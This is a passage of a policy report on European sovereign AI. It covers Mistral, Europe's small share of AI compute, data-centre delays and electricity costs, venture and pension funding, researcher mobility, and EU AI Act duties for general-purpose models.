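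In the same announcement, on 11 August, Mistral said it would host other developers' open models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A European customer can therefore run a Chinese model on a French company's service and keep the processing in Europe. This service meets the loosest definition of sovereign AI, secure access plus the power to switch, but not the definition that requires a home-built model. It also suggests that Mistral's own range did not cover what customers wanted that summer. In October, Stock questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese open models and warned that China might restrict their export, although Mistral was already selling access to one.

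### The other European developers, and Google DeepMind

No other private European company is close to Mistral in general-purpose models. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once Germany's best hope, but it gave up competing on large models and turned to helping companies and ministries use AI. It has since joined forces with Cohere, a Canadian developer. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes image generators. AMI Labs, in Paris, is Yann LeCun's company. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence and wants to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Black Forest Labs and AMI Labs may do well, but an index of general-purpose models can't measure their success. Publicly funded projects such as OpenEuroLLM and the Swiss Apertus also train language models.

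If Google DeepMind's Gemini models counted as European, Europe would have been at or near the frontier in October 2026. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index that month, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and five points below Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's country as the United Kingdom in one table but puts a Gemini model under the United States in another. Whether to count DeepMind as European depends on the purpose. It belongs in any account of European talent, because it shows that people in London can help to build a frontier model, but not in a count of models that Europe controls. An order to Google like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, could lock researchers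 in London out of systems they had built.

### What a few months cost in revenue

Part of the case for a European frontier model is that the best models are worth much more than those a few months behind. Prices partly support this. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored three points below Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index and cost half as much, at $10 per million output tokens (fragments of words) compared with $20. Large 4 costs $2.10, about a tenth of the price of Opus 5.5.

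The revenue gap is even wider. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Mensch said early in the year that he expected Mistral's 2026 revenue to pass €1 billion, which is less than 2% of Anthropic's figure.

The lag cannot explain all of this difference. Mistral gives away the weights of its main models, and most of its customers run them in their own data centres or cloud accounts. It also has far less computing power to sell. SemiAnalysis argues that open models could already do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, so some customers are paying more than they need to for the best model and may stop doing so.

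According to the newsletter Interconnects, the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it, but by then closed models can do more valuable ones. The leading developers earn their money before open models catch up. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive, automated work, and adds that only real revenue brings in more investment. On this view, a lag of a few months is expensive because a new ability sells at a high price during those months.

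Mistral's more immediate problem is that better models than its own are free to download. Artificial Analysis found that the preview of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. The October release halved the cost, to $2.06 per task, but that is probably still well above the cost of those models. Mistral therefore has to compete on something other than score or price. Stock says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask first for "business continuity", because they worry about losing access to a closed model if somebody cuts them off.

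## Why does Europe have so little AI computing power?

Mistral trained Large 4 on a cluster that draws 10 megawatts. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

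Apart from a shortage of capital, there are two main reasons. New data centres in much of Europe wait years for permits and a grid connection, and Europe has few customers besides the American cloud companies that are willing to rent a large data centre for a decade. Expensive electricity adds to the problem, though probably less than the debate suggests.

### How big is the gap?

Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute in May 2025 and China 15%. It lists clusters of AI chips and adds up their performance by country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share below 5% that year, and Negele and colleagues put Europe's at 5%.

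Compiling such a list takes a lot of guesswork because companies rarely publish how many chips they have. Where Epoch AI knows only a site's power supply, it estimates the number of chips from that. The French company Sesterce announced a 250-megawatt site with 200,000 chips, but that much power would run only about 120,000, so Epoch AI recorded the smaller number. For a one-gigawatt campus planned in France, the announced "500,000 chips" could mean 500,000 processors or a million, since each chip of the likely type contains two processors.

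The list also covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. It over-represents public machines, because governments announce theirs and companies often don't. This probably overstates Europe's share, since universities and public laboratories run many of its largest machines. But the list may also understate that share by missing AI chips that American cloud companies keep in ordinary data centres in Frankfurt or Dublin. The safest reading of the 5% is "a few per cent".

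Epoch AI has since tried another method, which tracks chips through customs records and adds domestic production. The October 2026 results, reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, show that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Europe shares the remaining 18% with the Gulf states, Japan, India and everyone else. The Chinese figure is less certain than the American one. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds.

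Europe's share of AI computing power may have risen a little since 2025, but the commonly cited figures have not changed. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Europeans in October to build more data centres, the Associated Press still put Europe's share at 5% and the United States' at 75% (Broadband Breakfast, *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout*, 2026).

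Europe has to build quickly just to keep its share of the world's AI computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In one scenario, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, Europe reaches 21 gigawatts by 2031 and still holds only about 5% of the world total. That implies a total of some 420 gigawatts, which looks very high. If the world builds less, Europe would need fewer gigawatts, but it would still have to grow as fast as the rest of the world to keep its share.

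### What makes a country attractive?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out why companies put data centres where they do. They compared the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the United States, Canada, Australia, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A data centre of that size is large but no longer enough for training a frontier model. They assumed that a hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud companies, owns it and pays for it with its own cash.

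The model includes the costs of chips, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a GB200 chip rents for $10 an hour when new and for less each year as better chips appear, that chips are busy 70% of the time, and that the owner replaces them after four years. The calculation covers twelve years, adds an estimate of what the business is worth at the end, and discounts future money at about 6% a year, roughly what capital costs the big technology companies. They run it once for an owner who waits for a grid connection and once for an owner who starts on gas generators, then average the two results.

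An American site comes out with a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion. The Emirates do about 3.5% better, and Germany comes last. Most of this ranking follows from "time to power", the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested what various misfortunes would cost the American site:

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877m |
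| Delay of one year | $543m |
| Electricity price doubles | $441m |
| Delay of six months | $353m |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338m |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221m |
| 20% tariff on servers | $172m |
| Hot climate, so more cooling | $60m |

Land and labour costs hardly matter because chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost of an AI data centre, and Nvidia charges much the same everywhere.

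The cost of delay can look surprisingly small. At full capacity the site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones over $2 billion of revenue, yet the loss is only about $550 million. The reason is that the owner also buys the chips a year later. Nearly everything moves back together, and what the owner loses is the interest on the whole project. If $V$ is the project's value, $r$ the discount rate and $t$ the delay in years, the loss is about

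$$V\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+r)^t}\right)$$

With $V$ at $10 billion and $r$ at 6%, this shortcut gives $566 million for one year and $837 million for eighteen months, close to the full model's figures. (The model works in whole years, which makes its results a little jumpy.)

The shortcut also shows that some companies would lose more than the table suggests. A start-up that pays 10% for capital would lose about 13% of the project's value over eighteen months, compared with about 8% for Google or Microsoft. An owner whose chips arrive on schedule and sit in a warehouse also loses more. So does a model developer, because its competitors train better models and win its customers while it waits. The calculation leaves out this loss to competitors, which matters most for a European frontier project.

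### Germany and the United States: a rough calculation

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate time to power at 42 months in Germany and 24 in the United States. At $550 million a year, the 18-month difference costs $825 million, though their table gives $877 million for a delay of that length. A 100-megawatt data centre in Germany therefore loses between 8 and 9% of its value because it opens later.

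Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, about half as much as the delay. The loss is proportional to the price increase, so German power would have to cost about three times as much as American power to cause the same loss. Draghi's 2024 report found that European companies paid two to three times the American price for electricity. The Carnegie paper's claim that "time swamps every other factor" is therefore too strong for the parts of Europe with the most expensive power, although a very large customer may well pay less than the average company.

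This calculation is rough. It uses an American site's revenues and taxes, and the 42-month figure is based on a handful of reference projects and the researchers' judgment. The researchers have moderate-to-high confidence in the American estimate and moderate-to-low confidence in the others. Their estimates leave out early planning and land permits, so the real German wait is probably longer.

The quarterly supply of new AI chips also doubles twice in eighteen months, so a site that would have added 1% of a quarter's new capacity on the American schedule would add about 0.25% on the German one.

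### Why does it take so long?

The biggest obstacle for most data centre operators is the grid connection. A grid has to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year, so before accepting a large new customer the grid operator studies the effect and often builds new lines. Developers lengthen the queue by applying in several places for sites they may never build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that two-thirds of requests "vanish" when developers have to pay to stay in the queue. Hajdari (2026), in *Europe is hungry for AI data centres*, describes a study that found waits of up to a decade and data centres running at half capacity. Germany's grid is among the most congested in Europe, and some developers have reportedly given up on it and gone to Belgium.

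Companies have responded by building farther from cities. The average European site planned for 2026 to 2028 is 175 kilometres from a major city, compared with 46 kilometres for those finished between 2022 and 2025, according to Reuters data cited in a Social Europe article.

Much of the existing grid's capacity goes unused most of the time. The International Energy Agency calculates that if data centres could cut their demand for 1% of the hours, the United States and the EU could together connect another 110 gigawatts. Data centres could do this by using batteries or temporarily moving work to another region, but few grid operators yet offer them a faster connection in return.

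Permits also cause delays, and the Centre for Future Generations calls administrative red tape the main bottleneck. It cites the Commission's action plan, which says that permits and environmental approvals for a data centre often take more than 48 months. That is longer than the whole German time to power in the Carnegie paper, but much of the permitting happens before the period that paper measures. The Centre is also campaigning for special zones with simpler permits. OpenAI's project in Abilene received its permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying.

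Equipment shortages affect everyone, so they can't explain why Germany is slower than Texas, but they do put countries that order late at a disadvantage. In North America, large transformers, which connect a site to high-voltage lines, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five.

The American lead is largely due to companies that don't wait for a grid connection. The 24-month figure is the average of two estimates, 30 months for sites that wait for a connection and 18 months for sites that start on their own gas generators. Without the generators, the gap with Germany would shrink by a third. European developers could also use generators, and the price of gas would not be the main obstacle. In the model, doubling the gas price adds only $20 million, so gas at five times the American price would add about $80 million, far less than the cost of a year's delay. Turbines are harder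 to get, since GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028. Gas generators also emit carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and European governments would have to relax their climate policy to permit many of them.

### Where electricity prices still bite

A company can train a model in Texas and run it in Europe. Running the model, known as inference, is the work that most needs European data centres, because privacy law or a customer's own rules may require a hospital's or bank's data to stay in Europe. Inference also uses power for as long as people use the model.

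Electricity also takes a growing share of revenue as chips age. In the Carnegie model, it accounts for less than 5% of an American site's revenue. Suppose it starts at 5%, and after a few years the chips rent for a third of their original price. They still use as much power, so electricity's share rises to 15%, or 30% if power costs twice as much. Owners usually train models on their newest chips and use older ones for inference, and those with cheap power can run the older chips profitably for longer.

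In a September 2026 article, Draghi worried that expensive compute would keep Europeans from using AI for low-value tasks, where a small difference in price decides whether AI is worth using (summarised in Chinese in Feng, 2026, *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*). Amazon's "sovereign" cloud in Germany already costs 15% more than its standard service.

High electricity prices are partly self-reinforcing. Electricity consumption in Germany and Britain has fallen by 15 to 30% since 2005, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), so the cost of the power lines is spread over fewer units. This raises the price of each unit and discourages people from switching to electricity. Data centres could reverse the process by buying a lot of power at a steady rate. Residents near proposed sites often fear that data centres will push up their bills, and they may be right where a new site needs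 expensive new lines. Draghi suggests making data centres pay for the grid costs they cause.

### Finland and France are not Germany

Finland is probably the best European location in the Carnegie comparison. If the United States took a year longer to build, it would fall behind Finland, the Emirates, Canada and India. Finnish authorities handle several permits at the same time, the country has a surplus of wind power, and cold air makes cooling cheap. But it still has too few transmission lines to carry all that power to where people want it. The research firm DC Byte found that Finland's data-centre load grew more than 70% a year between 2020 and 2025, second in Europe after Spain, according to EnergyTech's *Finding True North*. Some of that growth reflects a low starting point. Draghi says that an AI data centre in neighbouring Sweden costs only about a tenth more than in China.

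France has plenty of nuclear power and has tried to eliminate the wait for permits and grid connections. The government identified twelve sites where it has already dealt with the land permits, and four near power stations where a connection should be almost immediate. McKinsey reports that construction is picking up in France and the Nordic countries because energy is more abundant there. But most of the large French projects are still plans, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt-scale ones to match, at best, what American companies built years earlier.

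Germany's delay is therefore not typical of Europe as a whole. Britain takes about 34 months, and a grid connection there takes around three years in Scotland and five or more in the rest of the country. Most of the other countries in the comparison take two to three years. A company free to build anywhere in Europe could avoid much of the delay by choosing the far north, but few European companies have done so.

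### Who signs the contract?

A data centre developer needs a customer before it can build, since banks and investors lend against long contracts. The American cloud companies can sign these contracts because they already have millions of business customers, whose combined demand is easy to predict. A European firm that keeps its records in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud will usually look for AI there too, which gives those companies a reason to order more data centres.

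Operators that build data centres and rent out the space prefer large American cloud companies as tenants because this lets them recover their investment sooner. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* cites a Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for around 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028. Draghi says that most of the data centres now under construction in Europe serve American technology giants.

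European demand is scattered across millions of companies. According to Draghi, even the large ones tend to buy compute a year at a time because they don't know how quickly they will adopt AI. Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, therefore sells most of its capacity to American buyers. Draghi wants European companies to pool their orders and cites the long-term commitments that Mistral is collecting as an example to follow. Politicians have concentrated on supply, including the EU's planned gigafactories. The Berlin think tank interface has warned that too little of the debate is about whether there is enough demand to justify them.

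The Carnegie model doesn't measure how much differences in demand matter, because it assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue in every country. In the model, a 5% rise in steady revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of the site, roughly what Germany loses through its 18-month delay. A German developer with one reliable long-term customer could therefore be better off than a faster competitor without one. If European customers are as hesitant as Draghi says, quicker permits alone would mostly bring more American data centres to Europe.

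### Compute in Europe and European compute

The 5% figure covers computing power located in Europe, whoever owns it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of that is in Europe, so the European-owned share of world compute is probably below 5%. European companies can also own computing power abroad. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, has announced a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey, which would count as American capacity.

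Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so Europe could in principle train a frontier model on rented chips, but it would then depend on their owner. Nscale's chips may be in Europe and belong to a European company, but they do little for European developers while Americans are renting them.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same distinction for the whole AI supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions the report tracks, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. They note that neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location gives a government control by itself.

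A European government benefits from hosting an American data centre. It can tax the owner, inspect the site and enforce rules on where data may go, and it has more bargaining power with a company that has invested billions in its territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a bloc with a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could hurt others by threatening to switch it off, somewhat as oil exporters can. Europe has about that share, but it would be switching off machines that many of its own companies use. A host government also cannot keep a foreign model running if its owner withdraws it. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, European users lost access whether the model was running on chips in Frankfurt or Virginia.

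## Does Europe lack the money and the researchers?

Europe has about as many AI start-ups as the United States, and its universities train a large share of the world's AI researchers. But it has far fewer investors who can put a billion euros into one company, and American firms employ many of the people in Europe who know how to train the largest models. Although both shortages are real, money crosses borders more easily than most accounts of the problem assume, and the best-known statistic about researchers provides little information about Europe.

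### Paying for a model before it earns anything

A developer has to pay for chips, electricity and researchers before it has a model to sell. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive single training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Banks will lend against a data centre with a signed tenant, but rarely against a half-trained model, which is worth almost nothing to anyone else. The developer therefore sells shares, often to venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, expect most of them to fail and profit from the few that do very well.

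Startups raise money in rounds. A seed round pays for a prototype, Series A for a first product, and later rounds (B, C, D and so on) for growth. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the average early-stage AI deal in 2025 at $11.8 million and the average late-stage deal at $131 million. A frontier developer has to keep raising money because each model costs more than the last and loses much of its value when a better one appears. It therefore needs investors who have a lot of money and are willing to wait for a return.

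Some arithmetic shows why such a company is harder to fund than an ordinary start-up. Suppose it has a probability $p$ of being worth $X$ after $T$ years, and otherwise fails. If investors want a return of $r$ a year, the most they should think the company is worth today is

$$V = \frac{pX}{(1+r)^T}$$

In an invented example, a company has a one-in-four chance of being worth $20 billion in five years, and its investors want a return of 20% a year. The company is then worth about $2 billion today, and it can pay for a $1.1 billion training run by selling a little over half of its shares. If a smaller home market halves the prize to $10 billion, the company is worth only about $1 billion today and can't raise the money even by selling every share. A firm that needs only $10 million could raise it in either case. This may be part of the reason why Europe has so many AI start-ups and so few that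 train large models.

### Europe's share

EU start-ups received 6% of the world's AI venture funding in the first half of 2024, the figure people usually quote. According to the OECD, their share was also 6% for the whole of 2025, or $15.8 billion, compared with 75% for the United States. British companies raised another $13.8 billion, nearly half of it in three deals. With Britain included, Europe's share was 11%. Dealroom's *State of AI in Europe* (2026) also reports 11% for the period since 2023.

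Europe's share of worldwide AI funding jumped to about 18% in the third quarter of 2026. *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) reports that European AI companies raised $18.8 billion, based on data from the start-up database Crunchbase. Crunchbase's worldwide total for AI was $102 billion, according to *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026). But OpenAI had raised $110 billion in the first quarter and Anthropic $65 billion in the second, and neither closed a new giant round in the third. If Anthropic's round had come three months later, Europe's share would have been 11% again.

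The totals for start-ups of all kinds show the same thing:

| Quarter of 2026 | Europe | World | Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $25.7bn | $333bn | 8% |
| Second | $25.6bn | $227bn | 11% |
| Third | $25bn | $159bn | 16% |

The first two rows come from KPMG's *Q1’26 Venture Pulse* (2026) and *Global VC investment reaches US$560.4 billion at mid-year* (2026), and the third from Crunchbase, which counts a little differently. Europe's share doubled while its funding stayed flat. OpenAI's single round was larger than everything European start-ups of all kinds raised in those nine months.

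The third quarter looks less like a breakthrough for European models once data-centre funding and debt are counted separately. The data-centre builder Nscale raised $3.36 billion of the European total through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Tech.eu's *European startup funding Q3 2026* (2026) separates €19 billion of equity from €8.6 billion of debt, most of which Nscale raised, and loans suit data centres much better than they suit model developers.

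Statistics about "AI companies" also depend heavily on how each source classifies companies. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026) classed 61.3% of European deal value in the first quarter as AI, or over €13 billion. Tech.eu's *More capital, fewer deals* (2026) counted only €5.9 billion for AI in the first six months. Comparing figures from different firms can therefore suggest a trend that doesn't exist.

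The funding gap with the United States is widest in the late stages. Dealroom puts late-stage AI funding in 2025 at $12 billion in Europe and $141 billion in the United States. It calls this a ninefold difference, but by its own figures the difference is nearly twelvefold. At the middle, "breakout" stage, the gap is only threefold. A few companies account for much of the difference, since the five largest AI deals of 2025 totalled nearly $63 billion, more than twice what all British and EU AI companies raised that year.

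### Pension money

In America, venture funds get much of their money from pension funds and university endowments. Draghi's 2024 report found that pension assets in the EU were 32% of GDP, compared with 142% in the United States. In most EU countries, today's workers pay for today's state pensions, so no large pot of savings builds up. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden are exceptions and together hold most of the EU's pension assets.

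Even at 32% of GDP, the EU's pension assets come to about €5.8 trillion, since its economy is worth about €18 trillion a year. Investing 1% of those assets would provide nearly €60 billion. European pension funds could therefore finance several frontier developers without any pension reform, if they were willing to. Larger pension savings would also help venture investors sell their stakes, because they often need buyers of listed shares and pension funds are among the main ones.

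European venture funds are also too small for the largest rounds. To spread its risk, a fund will rarely put more than about a tenth of its money into one company, so a €1 billion fund can offer perhaps €100 million. S&P Global (2026) reports that European investors often lack large enough late-stage funds, so some of the most successful AI companies look for American investors, and a few move closer to them.

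The EU's answer is the Scaleup Europe Fund, a €5 billion fund that is managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT and invests from Series B onward. Under the one-tenth rule, it could put about €500 million into a single company, a sixth of the Mistral round it helped lead in September. The whole fund is about 5% of what OpenAI raised in the first quarter of 2026. It could make a difference to a robotics or software company that needs €200 million, but it is too small to fund a frontier developer through several generations of models.

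### Companies that leave

Draghi's report also found that close to 30% of European "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021 (40 out of 147), most of them to the United States. The pattern has continued. *State of European Tech 2025*, by the London venture capital firm Atomico, found that about 18% of European-founded companies were based outside Europe at the seed stage and about 30% from Series C onward, according to Startups Magazine's summary.

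Companies leaving as they grow may explain only part of the rise from 18% to 30%. Some do leave, but companies with an American base may also be more likely to reach Series C, which would raise the percentage even if none moved. A move also doesn't always take jobs out of Europe. American investors often prefer to own shares in a company registered in Delaware, so founders set up a Delaware parent and leave the engineers in Berlin or Paris. Europe then keeps the jobs but loses control of the company, which matters more for sovereign AI than for employment.

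The proposed remedy is a single European company law, the "28th regime", which start-ups could choose instead of national law. They currently incorporate under one of 27 national systems, each with its own rules on founding a company, issuing shares and giving them to staff, so a foreign investor needs a lawyer who knows the right system. Draghi wanted a 28th regime for innovative companies. Ursula von der Leyen, who calls it "EU Inc", promised in January 2026 that founders would be able to register a company online within 48 hours. Adoption of the law has been slow. The 100 days in the title of Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D, 100 days to save EU Inc* (2026), published on 11 September, end around 20 December.

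EU Inc would probably save small companies time and legal fees, and it might persuade some founders not to incorporate in Delaware. It would do little for frontier models. Mistral reached a valuation of €21 billion under French company law, and a new legal form would not lower the cost of a training run or bring the company more customers.

### Is capital scarce, or are the prospects poor?

Europe's AI companies could be weak because money is scarce, or because investors stay away, expecting them to earn less in a market divided by languages, national rules and buying habits. More public funding makes sense if money is scarce, but if returns are poor, it will mostly lose taxpayers' money until Europe becomes a better place to sell software.

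If good European companies were going unfunded, foreign investors could buy into them cheaply, and to some extent they do. Dealroom finds that over half of late-stage money for European AI start-ups comes from abroad, mainly from the United States. This suggests that a shortage of European money does not stop the best companies from growing, but it does mean that foreigners own more of them.

European investors also put more money into AI companies than European AI companies receive. According to the OECD, investors in the EU put $14.5 billion into AI companies around the world in 2025, and British investors put in $20.7 billion. Together that is $35.2 billion, while AI companies in the EU and Britain received $29.6 billion. Part of the British total probably belongs to foreign clients of London funds. Even so, it is hard to say that Europe has no money for AI.

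Funding has also responded quickly to better prospects. European start-ups raised 77% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and AI companies took 75% of the total, the highest share on record. Funding rose because investors changed their minds about AI and defence, without any European country rebuilding its pension system over that year.

The best evidence of poor returns comes from "exits", the sales and stock-market listings through which investors get their money back. Tech.eu counted 122 European exits in the third quarter, worth €700 million in all, while investors put in €19 billion of equity. The true value of the exits is higher, because buyers often keep the price secret. PitchBook finds that Europe's pipeline of AI companies preparing to list lags well behind America's. As an example of a European listing by a developer of language models, the OECD cites LightOn,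 a French company worth about €50 million when it went public in 2024.

North America had 11 acquisitions at a reported $1 billion or more in the same quarter. The largest was Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which three French founders had built up in New York. If they had built it in Paris, the sale would have made the third quarter a very good one for European exits.

Draghi's report took a similar view, arguing that barriers between national markets keep young companies from growing and so reduce the demand for finance. But the causes also reinforce each other. Exits are poor partly because Europe has few large buyers of shares, partly because so little of its pension saving goes into shares. Tech.eu's *Antler research reveals Europe's unicorn boom is masking an early-stage funding crisis* (2026) reports that fewer than one in ten seed-stage start-ups reach Series A, which fits either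 explanation. (Antler invests in very young companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion.) In *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI*, Pärson (2026), a partner at the venture firm Northzone, thinks that Europe has the money and that its problem is dependence on American technology giants.

For frontier models, poor expected returns look like a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Industrial companies led both of Mistral's latest rounds, ASML in 2025 and Samsung in 2026. Both sell to the chip industry, so they gain when anyone builds more AI, even if Mistral doesn't become very profitable. A pension fund doesn't get that side benefit. The shortage probably matters most for a second or third European developer, because there are few investors like ASML, and a developer that fails to win one over has few other places in Europe to raise a billion euros.

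### Where researchers train and work

Researchers are harder to count than money. The best-known attempt, by the Chicago think tank MacroPolo, looked at researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those it ranked in roughly the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. By then, 42% of the group worked in the United States and 28% in China. All other countries together, including Europe's, had educated 35% and employed 30%, a small net loss.

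These figures are four years old and describe the field before ChatGPT changed what companies pay for. They also leave out engineers who keep a cluster of 50,000 chips running and never publish a paper.

Later evidence covers broader groups. The think tank interface found in 2024 that the EU had about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States. Atomico's 2025 report says that Europe gains more technology workers from abroad than it loses, and that 81% of European AI founders now stay, up from 74% in 2016. But 18% of founders who have already built one company now choose America for the next, up from 10% a decade ago, and investors most like to back these repeat founders.

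Negele and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that little of the top AI talent works in Europe. The experts whose findings the European Commission published in July 2026 said that the EU trains a significant share of the world's AI talent, but listed attracting and keeping that talent among the problems to solve. Europe seems to have many competent AI specialists but few who have worked on a frontier model.

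Counting researchers by where they work can also mislead, because some work in Europe for American companies. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office to open its own office there, and six months later Meta hired all three. They may never have needed to leave Switzerland, in which case a survey of where researchers work would have counted them in Europe throughout.

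### Vacancies and pay

By one estimate, Europe has fewer than 0.63 candidates for each advanced engineering vacancy, so more than a third of the posts would stay empty even if every candidate took a job. But that ratio reflects the shortage at the pay on offer. An employer who doubled the salary would fill the post, quite possibly by hiring an engineer from another employer and leaving that employer with a vacancy.

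In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of the three Zurich researchers, publicly denied that they had received such bonuses. The usual gap between American and European pay is smaller but still large, and much of it is in shares. Shares are worth what investors think the company is worth, so the low expected value that keeps investors away from European companies also makes their job offers less attractive. Tax can reduce their appeal further. Belgium, for example, generally taxes share options when the employee accepts them, long before anyone knows whether they will be worth anything.

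A developer that could afford to train a frontier model could also afford to pay leading researchers. If it needed 200 of them and paid each $1 million a year more than a European company normally would, the extra cost would be $200 million a year, less than a fifth of the projected cost of the largest training run of 2026. Paying for chips is harder, and without chips the higher salaries would not attract many researchers, because they want to work where they can run large experiments.

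### The 87 researchers

Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. They infer that a partnership of middle powers could "call home" a large proportion of them, perhaps a majority.

The figure adds together two groups of people. One consists of those who come from a third country, wherever they work now. The other consists of those who work in a third country, wherever they come from. A Briton who has spent twenty years in California counts, and so does a Chinese professor in Toronto. Only 13 people fail the test, and they are Americans and Chinese working in America or China. If $A$ is the group from third countries and $B$ the group working in them, the figure is

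$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B| = 87$$

The people who could be called home are those in $A$ but not in $B$. The total would be 87 whether there were 80 of them or 10. The pool is small if most of the 87 already work in third countries and large if most work in the United States, though in that case it consists of people who have already chosen to leave.

"Third countries" also covers every country but two. India, Canada, Israel and Iran have all produced many well-known AI researchers. Counting Canadians makes sense for the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose, but it is of little help to a European government judging its own prospects. Geoffrey Hinton was born in London and made his career in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the blueprint, was born in Paris and works in Montreal. Either could count as coming from Europe, but it seems unlikely that Brussels could persuade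 them to return.

Old and influential papers collect the most citations, so a list of the most-cited researchers leans towards senior scientists. The engineers who trained last year's best models are mostly younger, and their employers publish less and less of their work. Abecassis and colleagues themselves point to Meta, which in 2025 had plenty of chips and data but appeared to lack a critical mass of leading researchers. A European project would also need that critical mass, which a group of famous professors would not provide.

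A researcher's birthplace does not show whether they are willing to move. The forecast by Abecassis and colleagues depends on high salaries, enough computing power and an inspiring project. These conditions are reasonable, but Europe does not yet meet any of them at frontier scale.

### Has anyone come back?

Europe has been trying to attract scientists since 2025, when the Trump administration cut research budgets and put pressure on universities. In May of that year the Commission announced €500 million over three years for "Choose Europe", a programme for researchers in every field. The offer makes sense for a biologist who has lost a federal grant, but an AI researcher at OpenAI has not lost any such funding. The programme's entire budget is also only about half the cost of one leading training run.

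The June 2026 directive against Anthropic, which also covered its foreign employees, may have given European researchers in the US a better reason to leave. A French or German researcher in San Francisco now knows that Washington can lock them out of their own work over a weekend. That could push some towards Europe, but there is little sign so far that many are leaving.

Yann LeCun made the best-known move since 2025 when he chose Paris for AMI Labs, though he kept his professorship at New York University. Mistral's founders had been working for Google DeepMind and Meta in Paris, not in America. A European developer would find it much easier to recruit researchers like them, who already live in London, Paris or Zurich and work for an American company, than emigrants in California.

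## What do EU rules require of frontier developers?

A frontier developer must obey three bodies of EU law. The AI Act regulates the model, data protection law limits the use of personal information in training, and copyright law limits the use of books, articles and pictures. The AI Act gets most of the attention, but complying with it costs little for a company that spends a billion euros on a training run. Data protection and copyright law are harder to plan for.

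### What every general-purpose model needs

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It separates models from systems, which are products built on models, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

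The consolidated law in the European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer must

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request,
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do,
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and
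- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

These duties also apply to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the two documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model. Mistral's Large 4 probably doesn't qualify because its licence limits selling it as a service.

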